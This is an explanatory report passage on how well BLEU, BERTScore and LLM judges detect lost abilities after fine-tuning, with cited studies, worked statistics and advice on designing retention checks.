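Even in translation, BLEU tolerates far more variation than people do. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, demonstrated this by counting. Take an answer of $k$ tokens in which $b$ pairs of neighbouring words also occur in a reference, and cut it wherever a pair does not match. There are $k-1$ pairs, so this makes $k-1-b$ cuts and leaves $k-b$ pieces. Every matching run of two or more words lies inside one piece, so shuffling the pieces cannot lose a match. The answer therefore has

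$$(k-b)!$$

possible orders, all of which score at least as high as the original. In their example, a machine translation has 18 tokens and 10 matching pairs, which allows $8! = 40{,}320$ orders. One of these begins "which will he was, when taken". For some translations in a 2005 competition, the number was greater than $10^{73}$. Words that match nothing can also change freely. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken" at no cost.

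A fine-tuned model is unlikely to start shuffling its words, but the argument also applies to whole sentences. If an essay's sentences are out of order, BLEU can lose only the few matching word sequences that span two sentences. A model that could no longer develop an argument step by step might therefore keep nearly all of its score. The problem is worse for open-ended answers, which usually share few word pairs with their references and so break into many pieces that can be reordered without lowering the score.

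In the same competition, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, seven entries translated Arabic into English, and the one that people rated best came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, while the other six entries were fully automatic. One of its sentences had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" where the reference had "meddling". The two judges gave this sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for meaning, but gave 3 and 2 to a competing translation with about as many matching word sequences.

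BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the entries' ratings for meaning with this entry included, and 87% without it. The other six entries were all statistical systems of one type, trained on the same texts, and their developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues found a similar problem with Systran, a translation program based on handwritten rules. Its BLEU score was slightly lower than that of a statistical system trained on only 1/64 of the available data, but three judges who rated 300 sentences from each system rated Systran much higher than expected from its BLEU score.

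"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" (2006) concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing similar systems. It advised against using BLEU to compare very different systems or to detect changes that affect only a few sentences in the test set.

A comparison before and after fine-tuning seems to belong to the first group, since the tuned model was made from the starting model, but the two may differ more in wording than those six statistical systems differed from each other. Fine-tuning can change the wording of nearly every answer, and BLEU underrated the edited entry largely because its wording was unusual.

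### Replies in a conversation

Overlap scores can penalize a sensible open-ended answer for differing from the reference answer. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a film. The reference reply turns the film down, while the system's reply accepts. Both replies are sensible, but BLEU gives the system's reply a score of zero.

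They collected several dialogue systems' replies to messages from Twitter and from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. The table shows each score's Spearman correlation with people's ratings of the replies. Spearman correlation compares two rankings.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, sequences of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, sequences of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
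| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Greedy matching of word vectors | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| One half of the human judges against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Like BERTScore, greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, but it uses one fixed vector per word regardless of context. None of the overlap scores had a correlation on Ubuntu that was distinguishable from zero. Each column is based on about 100 replies, so the true value behind BLEU's 0.34 could be from about 0.15 to 0.5. Part of BLEU's agreement on Twitter also came from matching punctuation and very common words. When the researchers removed these, the 0.36 in the first row fell to 0.20.

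A researcher can measure a difference between two models very precisely with a score that has little to do with the quality of their answers. Liu and colleagues also tested a score that averages the word vectors of each reply and compares the averages. On Ubuntu, it gave one system 0.130 and another 0.580, each with a margin of only 0.003. But its correlation with people's ratings of individual replies was slightly negative.

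These results are weaker evidence about today's assistants. The 2016 systems were far less capable, and the only reference was whatever the other person typed next. The correlations also pool replies to different messages. Some messages have a predictable reply, such as "you're welcome", so almost any system scores high on them. A check for forgetting compares two answers to the same prompt, which removes this source of variation.

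In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 48 automatic measures, including those in the common software libraries, to find the best one for each of five tasks. Only one task, sentence simplification, came with references. On that task, the measure that had done best on a separate set of examples reached a Kendall correlation of 0.25 with people's ratings, so it put about 62% of pairs in the same order as people did. LLM judges did only slightly better, at 0.27 and 0.29. Low agreement therefore partly reflects how hard it is for any automatic method to predict people's ratings of such texts.

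### Chatbot answers with strong references

The best evidence in favour of BLEU comes from Chang and colleagues. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. After removing ties and very long or very short texts, they drew a random sample of 889 prompts. The site stores no reference answers, so they had other language models write them. For each prompt, they checked whether the user had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score.

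| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion weights | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion weights | 77.6% |

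The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the detailed results. The second is probably more reliable, and it would put BLEU 3.4 points behind instead of 1.4. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU with five references was clearly better than choosing the longer answer, but the size of the gap between it and the reward models is less certain.

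With a single reference answer written by Claude, BERTScore and ROUGE-L agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. Averaging BLEU and reward model scores worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the two measure partly different qualities.

BLEU can give better answers higher scores when the references are good. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer that users preferred scored 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the preferred answer, like the reference, labelled the two languages and contained the figure 6.1. A reference written by a strong model is likely to share names, numbers and layout with other good answers, even when the request is fairly open.

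The benefit depends on the references. With references written by the smallest Qwen model, BLEU was less reliable than choosing the longer answer. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, BLEU's agreement tended to fall as the difference in length grew (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched sequences in long texts obscure the useful ones.

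They also compared types of request, using 18,219 pairs and references by Claude. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where people can write the same result in many ways. The writing result is evidence against the view that BLEU is useless on open-ended tasks. The mathematics result matters less for a retention suite, since a program can check most mathematical answers.

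The researchers also used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5 7B, a pretrained model, from 34.3 to 44.6 across four benchmarks of chatbot requests graded by an LLM judge, a larger gain than would be expected if BLEU rewarded only superficial imitation. Training with a reward model instead raised the score to 45.9. On creative tasks, BLEU training raised the score from 51.3 to 66.7. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 answers from the BLEU-trained model with those from the model trained with the reward model, without knowing which was which. One found the BLEU-trained model's answers at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

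SFT on the same examples reached 45.8 when run for the same number of training steps, so much of the gain may come from learning from good references, whatever the training method. In a smaller experiment, BLEU training with Gemini's long references left the average almost unchanged at 34.6, while training with the dataset's own references raised it to 45.3.

We can compare these results with those on conversations by converting the earlier correlations into shares of correctly ordered pairs. BLEU's correlation of 0.34 on Twitter corresponds to roughly 62%, and its 0.12 on Ubuntu to 54%. Most of the gap between these figures and 74.2% probably comes from better references and from comparing answers to the same prompt. Removing ties also made the task easier.

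### From choosing between models to detecting a small loss

BLEU's agreement with users' preferences on Chatbot Arena doesn't show that it can detect forgetting. The two answers in each pair come from different models, often of very different quality, and the user clearly preferred one. A fine-tuned model and its starting model may be so close in quality that a user would call most of their answers a tie.

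A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $g$ be the difference in quality between two answers, measured in units of the random noise in the difference between their BLEU scores. If the noise follows a bell curve, the better answer gets the higher score with probability

$$P = \Phi(g),$$

where $\Phi(g)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $g$. An agreement of 74.2% corresponds to $g = 0.65$, if all pairs differ equally in quality. When the difference is a tenth as large, $g$ is 0.065 and the agreement drops to 52.6%, which is close to tossing a coin. A researcher would need about 2,900 prompts for an 80% chance of telling the two apart.

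A new style adds a shift that does not average out. Let the tuned model be slightly worse, with the same difference of 0.065, but let its new style bring its answers closer to the references by 0.3 on the same scale. It then gets the higher score on

$$\Phi(0.3 - 0.065) = \Phi(0.235) \approx 59\%$$

of the prompts, although it is the worse model. More prompts only make the wrong result look more certain.

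The features that helped BLEU agree with users, such as layout, are among those that fine-tuning changes most easily. If a model stops using headings because its training examples had none, its answers may score lower on BLEU when the references have headings, whether or not the user wanted headings.

Ryan and colleagues define two measures that address this problem more directly. They take existing answers and make two altered versions of each, a deliberately worse one and a reworded one of equal quality. With $s_i$ as the score of answer $i$ out of $N$, the measures are

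$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{share of answers with } s_i^{\text{worse}} < s_i^{\text{original}},$$

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl|s_i^{\text{original}} - s_i^{\text{reworded}}\bigr|.$$

A useful score needs both sensitivity and stability. BLEU computed against the starting model's own answers, for example, has high sensitivity but poor stability. Agreement with users on pairs of answers measures neither property. A score could agree well with users by detecting large differences between models, yet miss every small loss within a single model.

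### Learning the references' wording

When a model trains on examples written like the references, its overlap scores can rise even if it has gained no knowledge. The effect is easiest to see in short factual answers. In *Improving Answer Extraction in Context-based Question Answering Systems Using LLMs*, Abdelghaffar, Alansary and Hamdi (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each reference is a short phrase copied from the paragraph, such as "Denver Broncos" for the question of who won Super Bowl 50.

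A chat model might reply "The Denver Broncos won Super Bowl 50." This is correct, but only two of its eight tokens and one of its seven word pairs match. With exponential smoothing, its BLEU score is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{7}\times\tfrac{1}{12}\times\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.11.$$

After fine-tuning, the model might reply with just "Denver Broncos". If the program leaves out sequences longer than the answer, the score is now 1. The model has learned to answer in a phrase instead of a sentence, but its knowledge of football hasn't changed.

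The table gives some of the measured scores, all on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | BLEU before | BLEU after | BERTScore before | BERTScore after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-Chat | 1.59 | 11.22 | 64.00 | 72.26 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.94 | 23.21 | 83.59 | 85.87 |
| BERT-tiny | 0.17 | 4.18 | 61.41 | 65.28 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.58 | 28.24 | 62.75 | 95.38 |

TinyLlama's BLEU score rose sevenfold. Abdelghaffar and colleagues take such increases as evidence that fine-tuning made the answers more accurate and reliable. Some of the increase probably comes from the model finding the right phrase more often, but the three overlap scores they used cannot separate this from the model learning to answer briefly. Counting how many answers contain the correct phrase before and after fine-tuning would come much closer to separating the two.

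In a retention suite, this effect can raise or lower scores. If the same language model wrote the training examples and the references, fine-tuning may raise the scores on every task, even those the model now does worse. If the training examples differ in style from the references, the scores may fall although the model has lost no ability.

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings of much longer answers. The researchers ran SFT on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with about 29,500 requests and reference answers. The references came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, an older OpenAI model and ordinary documents such as Wikipedia articles. Four of the researchers then rated answers to 150 new prompts without seeing the models' names. The average rating fell from 3.21 out of 5 before training to 1.93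 after.

Many of the tuned model's answers were vague, and some just said "I don't know". Li and colleagues partly blame casual and sometimes incorrect Reddit replies. The tuned model's answers had probably become more like the stored answers, so an overlap score could have risen while people's ratings fell sharply.

Their experiments with BERTScore as a reward show more directly that answers can become more similar to the reference without getting better. During reinforcement learning, the 3B model's reward rose by 0.25, but people rated its answers 3.23 on average, almost exactly the same as before. With GPT-4 as the judge, the share of good answers fell from 53.2% to 47.9% for the 3B model and from 38.9% to 6.5% for the 1.5B model.

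This seems to contradict the study by Chang and colleagues, in which using BERTScore as a reward raised Qwen2.5 7B's average on the four chatbot benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.2. One likely reason is that Chang and colleagues began with a pretrained model that still had to learn how to behave as an assistant, so imitating almost any competent assistant would help. Li and colleagues began with a finished assistant, whose own answers may often have been better than the references. Chang and colleagues also used five references per prompt, most of them written by strong models.

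Many researchers who check for forgetting are in the second situation. They start with a capable assistant and may take their references from a dataset that is several years old. If the assistant's answers are better than the references to begin with, they can become more similar to the references as the model gets worse.

### Shorter and longer answers

Fine-tuning often changes how much a model writes, as it did in the experiments of Thede and colleagues. If a model's answers used to be as long as the references and are now 36% shorter, with unchanged precision, the brevity penalty is

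$$e^{\,1 - 1/0.64} = e^{-0.5625} \approx 0.57,$$

so BLEU falls by 43%.

The same change can also raise BLEU. Suppose a model's answers are 140 tokens long and the references are 100. If the model shortens its answers by 36%, to about 90 tokens, and drops only words that matched nothing, every n-gram precision rises by a factor of about $1/0.64 \approx 1.56$. The new brevity penalty is about 0.89, so BLEU rises by about 39% ($1.56 \times 0.89 \approx 1.39$). Whether a shorter style looks like forgetting or progress therefore depends on the length of the references.

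Liu and colleagues measured this effect in real Twitter conversations. They divided the replies into those close in length to the reference and those that were longer or shorter by about six words or more.

| Measure | Similar length | Different length |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words | 0.172 | 0.101 |
| BLEU, up to two words | 0.074 | 0.042 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.659 | 0.625 |
| Human rating | 2.66 | 2.57 |

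Both BLEU scores were more than 40% lower for the second group, but people rated the two groups almost the same, and the small difference in ratings could easily be due to chance. The score based on averaged word vectors also changed little.

BERTScore has no brevity penalty, so it reacts much less to length, including when a shorter answer leaves out something important. In an invented example, an answer covers the first half of its reference well and omits the second half. The tokens it covers have best matches of 0.95. The others still find something vaguely similar in the answer, with best matches of 0.80. Precision is 0.95, recall is 0.875, and

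$$F = \frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.875}{0.95 + 0.875} \approx 0.91.$$

A complete answer in which every match scored 0.95 would have a BERTScore of 0.95. Leaving out half the content has lowered BERTScore by only 4%, whereas the brevity penalty alone would lower BLEU by 63%. BLEU is therefore more likely to raise a false alarm when answers become shorter, and BERTScore is more likely to overlook missing content.

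### Failure at the bottom of a narrow range

The untuned models in the SQuAD study show how high a raw BERTScore can be when almost every answer is wrong. Six of the 12 are small BERT-type models, which need training before they can pick an answer out of a paragraph, so they presumably chose phrases more or less at random. Their BLEU scores were between 0.17 and 1.52, but their BERTScores were all between 61.4 and 62.8. Abdelghaffar and colleagues suggest that BERTScores were higher than the other scores because the answers were still somewhat similar in meaning to the correct ones. A simpler explanation is that even unrelated texts get high raw BERTScores, which is the reason for rescaling.

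StableLM 2, the best of the untuned models, had a BLEU score of 19.36 and a BERTScore of 85.24. If fine-tuning on another task reduced it to the level of BERT-tiny, its BLEU score would fall by more than 99%, but its BERTScore would fall by 28%.

BLEU has the opposite problem in this study, because even good answers get low scores. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa-base reached 86.84 on ROUGE-L, so most of its answers were close to the references. Its BLEU score was only 28.24, probably because many references are too short to contain runs of three or four words. Good answers often get low scores on open-ended tasks too, so a low score does not by itself indicate failure. A score that starts near zero also has little room to fall if the model gets worse.

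### False alarms, missed losses and cancelling changes

After fine-tuning, a model's overlap scores can fall even though it has lost no ability, or it can lose ability without a noticeable fall in its scores. Several changes in score can also cancel out in the average. The table gives an invented example of each case, using BLEU averaged over a model's answers to open-ended prompts, all of which scored 0.20 before fine-tuning.

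| Error | What fine-tuning did | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | All answers are as good as before, but 36% shorter than the references instead of equally long | 0.11 |
| Missed loss | 2% of the answers become useless and now score 0.05 | 0.197 |
| Cancelling changes | 20% become useless and score 0.05, while the others move closer to the references' wording and score 0.24 | 0.202 |

A person who reads the answers whose scores fell most can usually recognise a false alarm. In the first row, they would find short, correct answers and see that the model had changed its style.

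The same method can find the loss in the second row, because the 2% of answers that failed score much lower than before, even though the average hardly moved. It can still miss a loss if a model reverses a fact but keeps the rest of its wording, as in the blood-pressure example, because that answer's score may stay high. BERTScore may fall only modestly even when an answer is completely irrelevant.

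Cancelling changes are the most misleading of the three when a study reports only averages. In the last row, the model has become useless for a fifth of the prompts, but its average BLEU score is slightly higher than before. A reader who sees the individual scores can tell that something has changed, since most have risen a little and some have fallen sharply, but not whether the 80% of answers whose scores rose are better or only closer to the references in style.

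## How should a check for lost abilities be designed?

Before fine-tuning, the developer should list the abilities that matter and decide how large a loss in each would be acceptable, because afterwards it is too easy to dismiss the test with the worst result as unimportant. The developer should then give the starting and tuned models the same questions under the same conditions, and check whether the results rule out a loss larger than the limit for each ability.

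### Set the limits first

Joshi and colleagues describe one way to use such a limit, which amounts to a forgetting budget. Of all the training settings $\lambda$ they could use, they choose the ones that solve

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \text{gain on the new task} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss of general abilities} \le \epsilon.$$

The loss in this formula is an average over the retention suite, so it can hide a severe loss in one ability, such as school mathematics in the results of Nayak and colleagues. Setting a separate limit for each ability is safer. The law firm might accept a loss of 5 points in school mathematics and 10 in Python, but only 1 in refusing harmful requests.

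Thede and colleagues sort losses into fixed bands, from "minor" (1% to 5% of the starting score) to "catastrophic" (more than 20%). The bands are useful for describing results but not for setting limits on acceptable loss, because they use the same thresholds for every ability. A 4% fall in refusing harmful requests may matter more than a 15% fall in the use of bullet points.

The developer also needs two sets of test items, one for choosing between training runs and one for reporting the result. Suppose ten runs have each lost 3 points, and chance shifts each measurement by about 2.9 points, independently of the others. On average, the run with the best score will appear to have gained about 1.5 points. Joshi and colleagues split their benchmarks this way, except for the tool-use test, which has only 97 items. They reached the same overall conclusions when they used the full sets for both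 purposes, so the problem was small in their case.

### Run both models under the same conditions

Both models should get the same items and prompts, the same limit on answer length, and the same decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Otherwise a difference in conditions can look like forgetting. For example, the untuned Gemma model's scores in two number formats differed by three points. A tight length limit can cause a larger error if the tuned model has started to reason at length and reaches the limit before it answers. Thede and colleagues keep the decoding settings fixed and average three runs of the whole suite with different random seeds.

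Using the same items also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the law firm gives both models the same 200 mathematics problems. The starting model solves 160 and the tuned model 154, so accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. If each model had received its own random set of 200 problems, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance error) would have been

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200} + \frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{200}} \approx 0.041,$$

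or 4.1 points. With shared problems, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and the standard error shrinks to about 2.9 points.

### Count the answers lost and gained

The smaller figure comes from counting the problems whose result changed. Suppose the tuned model fails 20 problems that the starting model solved and solves 14 that it failed. With $L$ items lost and $G$ gained out of $n$, the change in accuracy and its standard error are

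$$\Delta = \frac{G-L}{n} = -0.03, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{L+G-\frac{(L-G)^2}{n}} \approx 0.029.$$

The 95% interval, $\Delta \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, runs from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 2.7. The change is also not significant under McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 would occur about 39% of the time.

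The interval includes losses well above the firm's budget of 5 points, so the firm has not shown that the model is acceptable. Many studies would report this result as "no significant drop", and some readers would take that to mean no drop, but a small test can easily miss a real one.

Medical researchers also face this problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which treats the new drug as unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. A fine-tuned model would pass such a test only if every value in the interval were better than the largest acceptable loss. The table shows what happens if the firm uses more problems and the percentages stay the same.

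| Problems | Lost | Gained | 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant drop? | Loss of 5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 14 | −8.7 to +2.7 | No | No |
| 800 | 80 | 56 | −5.8 to −0.2 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 200 | 140 | −4.8 to −1.2 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the model passes despite a significant drop because the firm decided beforehand that it could accept a loss of this size. In the first row, the model fails even though no drop is significant.

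The firm can estimate in advance how many problems it needs. If fine-tuning causes no net loss but changes the result on 17% of problems, as here, about 530 problems give the model an 80% chance of passing. If the true loss is 3 points, the same chance requires about 3,300. With a budget of 1 point, the firm would need about 13,000 problems even if there were no true loss, or about 1,600 if only 2% of the results changed. A firm that can't run that many has to accept a larger budget or admit that its check is inconclusive.

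If a researcher tests each of twenty abilities for a significant drop at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a drop even when nothing has changed. Corrections such as Holm's, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, reduce this risk. Requiring the model to pass the non-inferiority test on every ability makes a good model more likely to fail without making a bad one more likely to pass.

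None of these intervals covers differences between training runs. Fine-tuning again on the same examples in a different order produces a somewhat different model, so a claim about a training method needs several runs.

### Make sure the output is an answer

Automatic graders can give meaningless results when a model's output isn't a real answer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show how this can distort a safety test. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on harmless data, then gave them 1,840 prompts that asked for something harmful or offensive. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, classified the replies. These are the results for Qwen3 4B, using the most accurate run on each task:

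| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on that task | Replies flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.0% |
| School mathematics with worked solutions | 72.8% | 8.5% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 75.3% | 14.2% |
| School science, answered with one letter | 86.9% | 48.7% |
| Reading comprehension, answered "True" or "False" | 90.1% | 5.2% |

The high unsafe rate in the last column after training on single-letter answers to science questions can reflect a lost ability to write replies rather than a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the output of one such model and found that most of its replies to the safety prompts were single letters. Llama Guard flagged many of them as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. The researchers also found incoherent replies after training on true-or-false answers, so the low rate of 5.2% in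 the last row may not measure safety either.

They recommend measuring the perplexity of the replies alongside any safety score. For a reply with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, it is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\Bigr),$$

where $p$ comes from a separate language model, in their case the old GPT-2. If GPT-2 gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and incoherent text scores much higher. Perplexity misses some failures, though. A model that repeats one sentence over and over can have a very low perplexity, since the repetition is easy to predict. Answer length and the share of duplicate answers are cheap additional checks, and someone should read a few dozen replies.

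The study also shows why the developer should choose the tests in advance. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful replies than before on one set of safety prompts and more on another. A researcher who picked the set after seeing the results could have reported that safety had improved or that it had worsened.

### Compare open-ended answers blind

For tasks without a checkable answer, a person or an LLM should see the prompt and both models' answers, then choose the better answer or declare a tie. The answers should be in random order, and the judge should not know which model wrote which. This method needs no reference answer, so the tuned model isn't penalized just for differing from one.

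The earlier formula also works here if each prompt the starting model wins counts as a loss. Suppose that on 200 prompts the starting model wins 70 times and the tuned model 55 times, with 75 ties. The net change is −7.5 points, with a 95% interval of about −18.4 to +3.4. This interval is wider than the one for the mathematics problems because more of the results differ between the models.

Such comparisons need many prompts. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* that about 114 comparisons give a 90% chance of detecting a model that wins 65% of the time, and that a model that wins 55% of the time requires about 1,050. A fine-tuned model with a modest loss of ability is probably closer to the second case, so most developers will need an LLM judge for at least part of the work.

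### What sways an LLM judge

LLM judges can strongly prefer one kind of formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025 compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. Other pairs matched an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that was meant to be no better. The table gives the share of pairs on which a judge preferred the formatted or longer version, minus the share on which it preferred the other, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

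| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so part of the judges' preference for markdown might be justified. But when two people judged 30 of the same pairs, they preferred markdown only 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The preference for length is less uniform, and it doesn't mean the judges ignored content. When Soumik cut answers short, leaving them incomplete, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

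Fine-tuning often changes a model's formatting, which can be mistaken for forgetting. Gemma and Llama used over 40% less formatting after SFT on legal data, and a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro could prefer the starting model's answers just because they have more of it. The developer can test this by stripping the formatting from both sets of answers and repeating the comparison. If the starting model's advantage disappears, the difference was in layout, and the developer has to decide whether users care about that.

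Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour an answer because of its position. Soumik found almost no preference for the first or second answer, with no score above 0.04. However, that test used two identical answers, which a judge can recognise and call a tie. The same judge might still favour the first answer when two different answers are about equally good. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, found that some often changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. A simple remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagree, which only doubles the number of judgements.

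Judges also tend to favour their own answers. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked during their work. Each model ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked it, and all eight models showed this bias. Because every judge ranked the same text, better writing by one model cannot explain the result.

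Other studies suggest that much of what looks like self-preference has a different cause. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, note that a model is often a poor judge of questions it gets wrong, so it may choose its own wrong answer out of uncertainty. They replaced that answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured how much more often the judge chose its own. With this control, only about half of the earlier results they re-examined were still statistically significant. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told whose selection they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

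These results are compatible if a judge ranks answers higher when they fit its own standards, whoever wrote them. A model trained to give cautious, detailed medical advice will also rank such advice highly, even if it can't tell which answers are its own. The work of Chae and colleagues supports hiding the names, but doing so would not remove this bias.

The starting model is therefore a bad judge of its fine-tuned version, because it would probably rate its own style higher, though none of these studies tested that case directly. Another model that wrote the training examples is also a bad judge, since the tuned model was trained to imitate it. A panel of judges from unrelated model families is safer.

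People should grade a sample of the same pairs, whichever judge the developer picks. The best combination of judge and method that Soumik tested agreed with human verdicts on 71% of 400 pairs. Agreement was much lower on another task. When Ryan and colleagues used two LLM judges to predict whether programmers would accept a suggested code edit, the Kendall correlations were only 0.07 and 0.03. The developer can also test the judge with Ryan and colleagues' method of making deliberately worse copies of answers. If the judge can't distinguish 50 of these copies from the originals, its finding of "no difference" between two models is weak evidence that they are equally good.

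### Test a difference in BLEU

Where a retention suite includes translation, the developer may want to compare BLEU scores before and after. The formula for the standard error doesn't apply, because corpus BLEU is not an average over sentences. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, proposed a method called paired bootstrap resampling. For a test set of 300 sentences, it works like this:

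1. Draw 300 sentences at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute BLEU for both models on this new set and note which scores higher.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times.
4. If one model wins at least 95% of the time, call the difference significant.

If the developer also records the difference in BLEU each time, sorts the 1,000 values and drops the lowest and highest 25, the remaining range is an approximate 95% interval. The developer can compare this interval with a budget, as with the interval for accuracy.

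Koehn tested the method on translation systems whose true difference in BLEU was nearly certain, because it was measured on 30,000 sentences. The table shows how often smaller test sets led to the correct conclusion that one system was significantly better.

| True difference in BLEU | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 84% | 100% |
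| 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| 4.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 300 sentences, the method failed to detect a real difference of half a point in 87 of 100 trials, and in one trial it identified the wrong system as better. Similarly, finding no significant drop after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model kept its abilities unless the test set is large.

The test items should also come from many different texts. Koehn found that one system's BLEU ranged from 21 to 37 across blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 when the 300 sentences came from across the collection. Neighbouring sentences share a topic and style, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of sentences from different texts, and the same is true of ten questions about one passage.

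A statistically significant difference in BLEU may still be too small for anyone to notice. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, compared BLEU with human judgments on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. They fitted a curve to show how often people preferred the system with the higher BLEU score, depending on the size of the difference. At a difference of 0.27 points, agreement was no better than chance. It reached 70% at 1.39 points and 80% at 2.34, although in the unsmoothed data it reached 80% at about 3.5. It never reached 90%. With a large enough test set, even a 0.27-point difference would be statistically significant.

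When one system was an improved version of the other, a 2-point gain in BLEU matched human judgments about 90% of the time, compared with about 55% for systems from different teams. The 90% figure may not hold for fine-tuned language models, because fine-tuning can change their wording a lot and hardly any of the systems in the study were large language models. The thresholds apply only to translation, and the study has none for BERTScore.

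### Do not use fixed pass marks

Some researchers judge overlap scores against a fixed threshold. Khan and Filkov (2026), in *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability*, cite earlier studies as suggesting that a BERTScore above 0.6 and a BLEU score above 0.4 indicate very good performance. They also say that no threshold is universally accepted and that the scores are a weak proxy for quality. They use the scores only to choose between models that extract recommendations from research papers, comparing the models on ten papers with 42 reference recommendations. They rely on human checks for the quality of the final results.

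These numbers do not work as general pass marks. The default English version of BERTScore gives two unrelated sentences about 0.83, so nearly any English text would pass. The BLEU mark would fail some good answers and pass some bad ones. The native English translator in the original BLEU study scored 0.26, while the false drug-trial answer scored 0.66.

A pass mark also doesn't account for the model's score before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning lowers BLEU from 0.80 to 0.45, the model still passes after losing almost half its score.

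The tuned model's score is more informative when compared with other scores from the same test set. The developer can score the starting model twice, with different random seeds, to see how much the result varies without any training. The developer can also compare each answer with the reference for a different prompt to find out what a useless answer scores. This baseline works for both BLEU and BERTScore and reflects the length and subject of the actual answers.

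### Where overlap scores still help

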